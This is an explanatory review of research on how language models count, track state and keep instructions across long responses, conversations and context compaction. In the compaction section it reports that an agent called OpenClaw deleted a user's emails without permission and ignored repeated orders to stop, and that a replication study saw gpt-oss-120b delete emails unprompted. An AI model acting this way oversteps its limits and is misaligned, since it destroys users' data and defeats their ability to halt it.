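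In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased line-breaking errors. The model normally breaks lines an average of 13.5 characters from the right place. Training it only to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal spiral cut the error to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after training on the line breaks themselves. But copying the improved spiral into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must also have changed something else that matters, so an imprecise count is only part of the problem.

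### Counting down to a required last word

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied a task much closer to the vaccine request. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts that combine a counted constraint (the sentence's length) with a terminal one (its last word), such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the right number. At 24 words, its median error was just under four words.

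To find where the model stores the target, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the requested length, for example 12 and 10 words. They cut off the 12-word response after nine words, then replaced activations in its prompt with those from the 10-word prompt. If "telescope" became likely as the next word, the replacement had changed where the sentence would end.

The replacement worked at the token "-word", which follows the number, from about layer 4 to layer 18, and had almost no effect in later layers. Three attention heads in layer 18 read from this token as the model writes. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one from the middle and one near the end, and their total output rises as the sentence nears the target.

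The target length stays at a prompt position, and later positions read it through attention, so the model doesn't have to pass it along from word to word. The heads compare the target length with the current position using two matching curves, as the line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't trace how the model computes its current position, so their experiment doesn't show whether it does so by recounting.

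The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the mark that closes each string. Replacing the activations there made the model predict a different end point for the next string. Dunefsky and colleagues also found these heads active near the ends of tweets in news articles, in haikus and in the cells of text tables.

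A model could use a similar comparison to detect that it has written five bullet points, but no one has tested that, and ten words is much shorter than a 200-token response.

### Tracking more than a number

Some tasks require a model to track a state that a simple total can't describe, such as the order of cups as someone shuffles them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, to give the order of three or five objects after every move in a sequence of 100 rearrangements.

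Applying the 100 moves one at a time would take 100 layers, one per move, which is far more than these models have. Li and colleagues found that the models learned one of two shortcuts instead, and saw no sign that they applied the moves one at a time.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves into larger ones. Write $a_t$ for the move at position $t$. After layer $\ell$, position $t$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ moves:

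$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t$$

The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. The parity-associative algorithm treats each rearrangement as a series of swaps of two objects. The model first works out whether the total number of swaps so far is odd or even, which is easier than finding the full order and rules out half of the possible orders. It then combines moves as before to find the correct order among those that remain.

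Several kinds of evidence distinguish the two. In the patching test, the researchers ran the model on two sequences that differed only in their first move, and copied activations from one run into the other at every position up to a chosen point.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Patching part of the sequence | Answer has the right order or stays wrong | Sometimes right except for odd or even |
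| Probe for odd or even | Fails, or works only in the last layer | Works from earlier layers |
| Sequences longer than in training | Odd-or-even and full answers fail at the same length | Odd-or-even answers stay correct for longer |
| Attention | No heads that pick out odd moves | Some early heads pick out odd moves |
| Order of learning | Both together | Odd or even first, then the full order |

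A model's architecture and starting weights mostly determined which algorithm it learned, but the order of the training data sometimes changed the result. Both algorithms recompute the state from the visible moves and reuse partial results from earlier positions. Accuracy fell steeply on sequences longer than those in training.

These models were trained specifically for the task, so the results show what a transformer can learn, not what a chat model does when it writes a list. Counting to five is also an easier task. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems into classes by difficulty. Checking that a list has exactly five items falls into one of the easier classes, while tracking five shuffled objects falls into the most general one.

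### Counting items

Even strong models lose count of identical items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. The typical model was reliable up to about 50 items and the best up to 627. Beyond its limit, each model's accuracy collapsed suddenly. Letting a model reason first made no difference in the median case, although it used 224 times as many tokens. When every item looks the same, a model can't easily keep track of which ones it has counted.

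Dai and Fan then probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe on the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, but a probe on the last layer was less accurate. When the string exceeded a model's limit, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true number, while the signal in the last layer fell. Much of the failure therefore happens after the model has formed a count and before it gives an answer.

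Researchers have found evidence that models store a count of items. They replaced the activations at the last few items with those from a string of a different length, leaving the text unchanged. The model then continued from the other string's count, whereas a full recount of the visible items would have given the original number. The model has too few layers to count dozens of items by adding one at a time. It may instead compute counts at many positions in parallel and then rely mainly on the most recent counts.

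Reasoning does help when the items are different. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. With reasoning, the models listed the records one by one as they found them, and average accuracy across all the lengths and counts tested rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

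When Qwen3-8B used reasoning, a simple classifier could tell from the activations at each listed record how many the model had listed so far, with 98% accuracy. Without reasoning, the classifier's accuracy at the records in the passage was only 46%. This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the 98% comes from numbered lists, where the model had just written the number. But Shan and colleagues found key parts of the same mechanism when models listed the records as bullet points without numbers. Their interventions suggest that the model keeps an internal counter and updates it with each item. The bullet points about vaccines in the running example also differ from one another, and there are only five, so the model may well keep such a count there.

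### How much is left to write?

Models also contain a rough estimate of how much longer a response will be. The activations at the end of the prompt already give some indication of total length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations during the response improve this prediction. They compared three ways to predict the number of tokens left: always giving the same number, taking the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracting one per token, and applying a linear probe at every token. The table gives the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens.

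| Task | Same number every time | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task. In those cases, the activations contain more information than an early estimate carried forward. The extra information could come from the response so far, since a half-finished calculation shows roughly how much work remains.

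The estimate can also rise. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving a maths problem, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average. The model's activations may have encoded that more work remained, or the probe may just have learned to respond to that word. Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations changed the average response length on school maths from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. But the researchers didn't compare this with adding a random direction, and they say their results don't show that the model normally uses the estimate.

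An average error of 37 tokens is also far too large for placing a closing sentence. To write "Ask your doctor" in the right place, the model needs a more precise cue, such as the end of the fifth bullet point.

Signals that predict whether a model will stop at all are weaker still. *Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model failed to finish its reasoning within 10,000 tokens on 43.5% of hard maths problems. Probes applied after 50 to 300 tokens predicted these failures with scores of only 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Measures of repetition and uncertainty in the output scored 0.53 to 0.60, and the difference from the probes was not statistically significant.

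Recurrent networks give a much clearer example of a carried count, because they can't reread earlier text. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small networks to copy a sequence a requested number of times and then stop. The networks learned to represent the number of copies left in their internal state, and did so in the same way regardless of how many copies were requested. When Dräger changed the state to represent one fewer remaining copy, the network stopped one copy early, with the rest of the output correct, in 94.4% of new sequences. Linear recurrent models, which are closer to the recurrent layers in today's hybrids, seemed to use a different mechanism.

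### Does a better count make models obey?

Instructions about length test whether a model can act on its count of how much it has written. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to write a requested number of words. They rewarded the models for reaching the target and also trained them to count the words in their own responses. On LIFEBench, a benchmark of length instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 53.8 to 80.6. The other three started between 40.9 and 46.0 and reached 66.4 to 77.5.

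In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could estimate the length of a finished response from layer 2 onwards, but at the first token of the response they could predict its length only from about layer 10. This matches the other studies, in which models measure the visible text in early layers and compare it with a target in later ones.

Counting more accurately helped the models only once training had also taught them to use the count. Practice at counting had almost no effect by itself, moving Llama-3.2-3B's score from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. But when Zhang and colleagues then added the reward for reaching the target, the models scored about 4 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone.

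## Which instructions are lost in a long response?

A model told to write "Ask your doctor" after its fifth bullet point may fail to do so even if it can count its bullet points. Psychologists would call a similar lapse in a person a failure of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at nine o'clock or passing on a message when a colleague arrives. Retrospective memory is recalling something when asked. A person can have one without the other, since people who forget to take a pill can often say exactly when they should have taken it.

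*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses psychology's division of prospective memory into four steps: forming an intention, keeping it, starting to act at the right moment, and carrying out the action. A model can keep an instruction and still fail at either of the last two steps.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, calls the behaviour of language models a "functional analog" of prospective memory. The term implies similar behaviour but not a similar mechanism. People usually have to hold an intention in mind, whereas a model can attend to the prompt as it generates each token.

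### Format instructions with a second task

Mittal took 90 requests from IFEval, a collection of prompts with format instructions that a short program can check. There were six requests for each of 15 kinds of instruction. One request asks for an article written entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the end of each request, after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school maths problems. The whole study used over 8,000 prompts and three models: o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

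The models followed the format instruction 86% to 89% of the time when they had no second task. Adding one lowered compliance in every combination of model and task, by 1 to 20 percentage points in the detailed results (the abstract gives a range of 2% to 21%). Ten of the 18 drops were statistically significant, with no correction for the number of tests. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between instructions. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, when the second task was a single maths problem.

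| Instruction | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use only capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Three of the rows match the constraints in the vaccine request. Compliance fell sharply for the closing phrase and the number of bullet points, at least in DeepSeek, but barely fell for the ban on commas. With six requests of each kind and three runs, a single response changes a figure by about 6 points, so the exact size of each drop means little. Mittal relies on the overall pattern and explains it by timing. The model has constant opportunities to enforce a ban, but a closing phrase is due only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction.

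The rule to write in capital letters doesn't fit this explanation. It also applies at every token, yet all three models lost 17 to 22 points on it. The layout of the prompts may be part of the reason. A model might write the article in capitals, or end it with the required phrase, and then answer the maths problem in ordinary text. The program checks the whole response, so it would record a failure even though the model had followed the instruction for the task it came with. The same model would pass the bans on commas and certain words, because the answer to a maths problem can easily avoid them. Some of what Mittal counts as forgetting may therefore be uncertainty about how much of the response an instruction covers.

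The format instructions also made the models worse at the tasks. On a single maths problem, accuracy fell from 93% to 86% in o4-mini, from 88% to 84% in DeepSeek and from 94% to 83% in Llama. Mittal's abstract highlights a much larger fall, from 93% to 27% in o4-mini, but that compares one problem without a format instruction to three problems with a format instruction.

### Does a reminder help?

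Mittal also tested a more prominent instruction, placed first under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION". The prompt ended by telling the model to remember all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in all 18 combinations, higher than without a second task.

The closing reminder probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. These prompts left out the original writing task, so the format instruction clearly applied to the one task that remained. The responses were also shorter, averaging 317 tokens instead of 624 with one maths problem. In another experiment, Mittal added or removed only the reminder, in prompts with one to five format instructions. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. Its effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but much of that variation may be chance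 because each condition had so few prompts.

In the same experiment, o4-mini always complied when given one format instruction and no maths. With five instructions, it met all of them in only 55% of responses, and in 33% when it also had three maths problems to solve. The corresponding figures for Llama were 95% and 75%. Part of any such decline occurs because each added instruction is another chance to fail. If a model follows each of five instructions 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all five only 59% of the time.

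*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that failures on different constraints are close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs. The higher correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that refers to that number.

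Strong recent models are less affected by instructions that apply to other parts of a text. *LIFT* (2026) tested models on documents in which each section had its own constraints, and measured how constraints elsewhere in the document affected compliance. Each step up in the number of those other constraints lowered compliance by 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and almost nothing for Kimi K3, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. This advantage doesn't help when every constraint applies to the whole text, as in the vaccine request.

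### Are bans really safer?

A ban gives a model many chances to obey, but also many chances to slip. Suppose it has the same small probability $p$ of breaking the ban at every token, independently of the others. The probability that it keeps the ban for $n$ tokens is then

$$P(\text{kept}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the model keeps the ban 82% of the time over 200 tokens, but only 37% of the time over 1,000. So a ban that looks safe in short responses may fail in long ones, whereas the model has to get a closing sentence right only once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* lists avoiding a letter among the constraints that degrade fastest, along with counting words and keeping words within a set length. For each of these, models scored about 50 percentage points higher on understanding the rule than on following it throughout the response.

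In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found almost the reverse of Mittal's pattern. Models read eight format rules in a file at the second turn of a long software-debugging conversation. Five rules banned something, such as bullet points, and three required something in every reply, such as a fixed tag at the end. Later, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

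Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it met the three requirements every time. Three other models had results for individual rules. Two showed the same contrast, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

What the model has already written may help explain why the two studies' results differ. In Gamage's conversations, the closing tag was due in every reply, so by turn 16 the model had many examples to copy. In Mittal's prompts, the closing phrase was due only once, so the model had no earlier example. Models also tend to use bullet points in long reports but rarely need commas to answer a maths problem, so a ban on bullet points may be harder to keep. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways, but it gives little reason to expect a model to lose every closing instruction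 or keep every ban. "Ask your doctor" is closer to Mittal's case, because it appears only once.

Few studies test instructions deep inside a single very long response. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections, some with extra constraints. Most of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, met the constraints in texts of 5 to 50 sections. In the longest texts, 100 sections had to meet a constraint, and no model delivered more than 40 that did. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in a text of 500 than in one of 200. A text that ends too early also misses every constraint due after that point. All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

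### Knowing a fact and noticing that it matters

Mittal's tests can't distinguish a model that has lost track of an instruction from one that has it but doesn't apply it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by testing the same conversations with two different endings. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other subjects for several turns, and then writes "I've arrived." A good assistant would mention the cello without being asked. The other version ends with a direct question, such as where the cello is.

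GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave the unprompted reminder more than 90% of the time when the prompt contained only the original remark and the final message, but less than 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. For Qwen3-235B, an open model that reasons before it answers, the reminder rate fell from 96% to 44%.

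GPT-4o could therefore still retrieve the information at that length. A direct question helps by naming the thing to look for. "I've arrived" doesn't mention a cello, so the model has to notice that an earlier remark has become relevant. The two messages deliberately had almost no words in common in most of the benchmark's categories. In one category, where the final message tends to repeat words from an earlier rule, the reminder rate stayed at around 90% even at 100,000 tokens.

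Some conversations included another request in the final message, such as a question. In others, the user had already dealt with the problem, so a reminder was unnecessary. The table gives the share of correct responses in conversations of about 2,500 tokens. In the last column, a correct response is one without a reminder.

| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
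|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

GPT-5.2 with reasoning was by far the best at giving needed reminders, and it still gave 93% of them in conversations lengthened to 40,000 tokens. But it also gave a reminder in 56% of the cases that didn't need one, compared with 17% for GPT-4o, so some of its success comes from a greater tendency to give reminders, needed or not. That tendency can't explain all of its success, because when another request competed with the reminder, its lead over GPT-4o was larger than the gap between their rates of unneeded reminders.

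A remark about a cello is also vaguer than an instruction to end with a particular sentence. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request, such as asking for a warning if the user forgot. In the cello example's category, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57% to 100% in the shorter conversations and from 31% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. The results for unprompted reminders may therefore overstate how often models would miss an explicit instruction, but explicit requests still failed more often in longer conversations.

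A hard task in between also seems to make a model more likely to lose an instruction. Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition maths problem before the user's final message, with all its reasoning left in the conversation. It gave needed reminders about 76% of the time after the shortest solutions, which were around 3,000 tokens, and about 40% of the time after the longest, which were around 50,000.

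Zhang and colleagues suggest that a problem can use up the model's capacity as well as lengthen the text. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, reminders came after 47% of the correct ones and 38% of the wrong ones. They call this difference robust, but with 272 correct and 143 wrong solutions, it is only about 1.8 times its standard error, and the relation between reminders and length is much clearer.

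### Reminders at the wrong moment

In a longer task, a model also has to choose when to act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) took models through 80 steps of a simulated week. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its pending tasks were due. Some tasks depended on the time and others on events, some of which the model could discover only by checking a source such as email. The F1 score falls when the model misses a task or acts without reason.

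The average score across eight models rose from 60% to 65% when each model could choose whether to receive regular prompts to check for tasks. GPT-5.4 scored highest in this setup, at 79%. Forcing a prompt every 30 simulated minutes lowered the average to 58%. The models caught more of the tasks that required checking the clock or another source, but their unnecessary actions rose from 199 to 489. When the models kept a written list of tasks, they took 134 unnecessary actions and averaged 63%.

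Bei and colleagues found that giving a model better access to earlier information can also make it act at the wrong time. With a system that retrieved relevant earlier text, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 57% of tasks on the same benchmark instead of 48%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 75%. With the researchers' own system, which stores pending intentions separately and checks whether each one is due, it completed 64% of tasks and had a false-alarm rate of 8%. The model evidently has to recognise when an intention is due as well as retrieve it.

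### Drift over many turns

Instruction drift occurs when a model follows an instruction less reliably as a conversation or response grows. Earlier work reported it within eight rounds of conversation, but many recent models keep a single rule for much longer. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation without repeating it. Average success was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The results for individual models need some caution, because the paper's tables give two different averages for GPT-5.4-mini, 98% and 89%.

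For each failure, Zhu and Yuan used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to state the rule. It could in 70 of the 79 cases. They then tested the other six models in conversations of up to 50 turns. At turn 50, these models could always state a numerical rule but followed it only 79% of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the response. In these cases, the model had retained the rule and probably detected that it applied, but carried it out incorrectly.

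Instructions are harder to follow when they change during a conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested constraints over 50 turns, and in its most demanding setting, most models fell below 60% by the end. The age of the constraints alone can't explain the drop, because the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

Personas can drift too, and how far they drift depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's activations moved away from its usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. They moved only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

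*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to correct drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) describing a day at school. Four models rated the student's symptoms every four turns, using a questionnaire designed for human observers.

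Repeating the full persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Waiting for signs of drift before intervening worked no better than following a fixed schedule. An instruction written for the behaviour that had changed reduced drift by 87%, but no method eliminated it. The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the model that wrote the instructions had access to the ratings on the same questionnaire used to measure success.

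### When a summary replaces the instruction

In all these tests, the instruction stayed in the model's context. It often doesn't in software agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools. When the text approaches the model's limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model can no longer attend to it.

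Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Yue says that this had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It then tried to delete emails and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop.

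The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue. The explanation doesn't account for all of the agent's behaviour, because a summary made before the orders to stop can't have omitted them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that were easy to find, and hadn't worked out why the agent acted as it did.

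Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a similar inbox task with the same kind of instruction. In 100 sessions, the model never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletions, and the model deleted emails in 30 of them.

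The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since some deletions remained, the summary may have changed the agent's understanding of the task in other ways. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

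Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different instructions in long conversations and checked whether compaction preserved them. On average, the methods kept only 17%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. More instructions were kept in shorter texts. Some methods kept about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations, but far fewer at 100,000 tokens.

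An agent can lose such an instruction and still do its main job well. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows on long tasks and found that their performance hardly changed when compaction began at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A summary normally preserves the goal and the next steps, which is what most benchmarks reward, but it can omit an instruction not to delete anything without making the task harder to finish.

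Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of users' standing instructions by using a separate program to extract them and add them to each summary. When a model then had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, it chose the one that followed it 93% to 96% of the time.

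## Why do instructions fade, and what restores them?

A common explanation for drift is that an instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. The weights in each attention head sum to 1, so every new token competes with the prompt. If a head gave equal weight to every token, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ others would receive

$$\text{share} = \frac{P}{P+t}$$

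A 500-token prompt would then receive half the attention after 500 more tokens and 5% after 9,500. The vaccine request is about 25 tokens long, so its share would fall to 11% by the end of a 200-token response.

Trained heads don't spread their attention evenly, however. Suppose a head gives every prompt token a score that is higher by $g$ than the score of any other token. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score, so each prompt token counts $e^g$ times as much:

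$$\text{share} = \frac{P e^g}{P e^g + t}$$

With a gap of 2.9, the 500-token prompt would still get about half the attention after 9,500 more tokens. To keep the same share, the gap has to grow by only about 2.3 each time the later text becomes ten times longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic rule.

The gap can't grow forever, because scores in standard transformers have an upper and a lower limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with such limits, attention must eventually spread out as the text gets longer. But the text may have to be very long before this happens. Xiang found that the highest and lowest scores in the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, typically differ by 17 or 18. A token that scored 17 above all the others would still get 96% of the attention in a text of a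 million tokens.

A head also doesn't have to attend to an instruction all the time. The Llama heads that detect when a sentence has reached its requested length have their strongest combined output near the end of the sentence. An instruction's average share of attention over a whole response could therefore be low even if its share is high at the few tokens where it matters.

### Attention across a conversation

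The hypothesis that fading attention causes drift draws heavily on an experiment with models now several generations old. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test whether a copy still followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored how well the answer followed the prompt, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

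Averaged over 200 conversations, the model's obedience to its own instructions fell within the eight rounds. The model also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, although it had access only to that chatbot's messages, not its system prompt.

Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention on the system prompt in the smaller LLaMA2-7B, and plotted it for one attention head across 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the growing text diluted attention evenly, the share would instead fall with every token, whether the token came from the user or the model.

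They suggest that the model's own tokens have activations similar to the prompt's, while the other party's messages add new directions that compete with the prompt. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer without feedforward networks or normalisation. They also note that attention to the prompt and instruction-following declined together in their experiment, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

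The vaccine response is a single reply, so this result gives no reason to expect its instructions to fade. But one head in one small model is weak evidence. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes attention to the prompt as falling during a single long response too. It treats a drop in the last layer's average attention weight on the prompt as a sign that a model is using its instructions less.

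Attention weights can be misleading, however. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, which carries little information about the rest. A head might therefore seem to attend to the prompt while taking almost no information from it.

### Two prompts with the same continuation

Xiang, an independent researcher, measured the prompt's effect on the activations themselves. The method uses teacher forcing, so two different prompts come before exactly the same text. If $h_l(x,t)$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, at the $t$-th token after prompt $x$, the difference between the two runs is

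$$\Delta_l(t) = h_l(x',t) - h_l(x,t)$$

In one pair, the first prompt began "It was raining in Paris today" and the second had "snowing" instead of "raining". Other pairs were paraphrases, translations into French or unrelated sentences. The main measurements used 100 pairs of each kind, and each pair came before eight Wikipedia passages.

Xiang averaged the difference over the eight passages to isolate the part that doesn't depend on the continuation, and found that the average shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. The table gives $\alpha$, which is higher when the difference fades faster. An exponent of 1 matches the rate at which the prompt's share of attention falls when attention is uniform.

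| Model | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponents in trained models were mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, about a quarter of the difference present at token 20 would remain at token 200. Part of this decline occurs because the direction of the difference changes and depends increasingly on the continuation. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the size of the difference shrank more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57.

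A larger difference between the prompts produced a larger initial difference in the activations, but that difference faded at about the same rate. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word.

The difference faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones with random weights. In Pythia-160m, the change came between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000 training steps.

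Faster fading isn't necessarily a defect. Nothing in a Wikipedia passage depends on whether it was raining or snowing in Paris, so a good predictor should give that sentence little weight. Xiang also found that the difference faded more slowly when the continuation's sentences were shuffled. For one-word changes in Pythia-1b, shuffling lowered the last layer's exponent from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers more useful recent material, which displaces the prompt, but didn't test this explanation.

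Unrelated continuations can't fully explain the fading. In a preliminary run, Xiang used continuations that the model had written from the prompt, and the exponents changed by no more than 0.1. But these prompts only set a scene, so the experiment doesn't show how fast an instruction fades when the model still has to act on it.

The measurement also covers only the information the current position has already read from the prompt. A later position can still read the prompt from the cache when something in the text makes it relevant.

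### What the theorem does and doesn't establish

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference after the last layer. For a transformer with $L$ layers and prompts of at most $P$ tokens,

$$\lVert\Delta_L(t)\rVert \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ depends on the model but not on $t$. In shorter notation, the limit is $O(P(\log t)^{L-1}/t)$. For large enough $t$, the $t$ in the denominator outweighs the logarithms, so the difference eventually shrinks towards zero.

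The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded, which follows from the way these models rescale each vector before attention. It also assumes that the vectors never get too close to zero before this rescaling, because stretching a tiny vector would magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked the second assumption on the texts in the experiments but can't guarantee it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models whose attention reaches back only a fixed number of tokens, or hybrid models with a recurrent state.

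The proof works through the network layer by layer. Write $\delta_l(i)$ for the size of the difference at the $i$-th continuation token after layer $l$, and $\bar\delta_l(i)$ for its average over the first $i$ continuation tokens. With constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that depend on the model,

$$\delta_l(i) \le a\,\delta_{l-1}(i) + b\,\bar\delta_{l-1}(i) + c\,\frac{P}{i}$$

The first term is the difference already present at the same position. The second is the average difference over all continuation tokens so far, which this position can pick up by attending to them. The third is the contribution from attending directly to the prompt. It shrinks as $1/i$ because the prompt's share of the attention shrinks at that rate.

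The continuation tokens are identical in both runs before the first layer, so only the third term applies and the difference after the first layer shrinks as $1/i$. In the second layer, positions can also pick up the average of those differences, $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots, 1/i$, which is roughly $(\ln i)/i$ and so adds one logarithm. Each further layer can add another, which gives the power $L-1$. Xiang shows that the difference does shrink at this rate in a simplified model with uniform attention, so a better proof couldn't remove the logarithms in general.

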